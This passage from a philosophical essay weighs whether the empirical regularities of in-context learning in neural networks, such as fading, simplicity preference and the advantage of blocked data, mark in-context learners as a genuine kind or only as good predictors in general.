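A critic could accept all of this and still deny that these regularities are specific to in-context learners. Someone doing the Bayesian calculations by hand would also show the error curve and the preference for simpler hypotheses, as would a computer program that had never been trained. The connection between prediction and compression holds for anything that predicts one item at a time. Even the trade-off between loss and complexity is part of a general theory of training, and Singh and colleagues describe fading as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, in which a network switches to a more general solution after long training. Emeralds fall when dropped, but so does everything else, so this is no reason to think that emeralds are a kind. On this view, the real kind is "good predictor", and in-context learners follow its laws only when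 they predict well.

The best reply is that "good predictor" is too broad a category for these laws. The network that memorized doubling predicts its training data perfectly, but it answers 6 to the query 3 whatever examples come first, so it has no error curve and no preference among hypotheses. The laws apply to good predictors of data from many tasks, where the context helps to identify the task, and a trained network of that sort is an in-context learner. But if this reply is right, the laws don't cover poor in-context learners, such as the small Qwen models that gained nothing from altered arithmetic, and the category still includes the person with pencil and paper.

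A stronger reply would need regularities that distinguish in-context learning from in-weights learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) describes one. In-context learning works better when related examples come in blocks, whereas in-weights learning works better when they are mixed. Mixing helps in-weights learning because training on one block can overwrite what the network learned from the previous one. In-context learning avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. But a recurrent network can overwrite its state, so the advantage of blocks may not carry over to an LSTM or Mamba.

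Fading is the other good candidate. It requires a system that could solve its training task either from context or from its weights, and that shifts from context to weights as training continues. It therefore can't happen to someone calculating by hand, or to a network whose input never includes examples. This is much closer to a law about in-context learning itself, but the evidence for it comes from transformers. Lee and colleagues' best recurrent networks learned in context on the same kind of bursty data, so researchers could test whether fading occurs in them too by training them for as long as Singh and colleagues trained their transformers.
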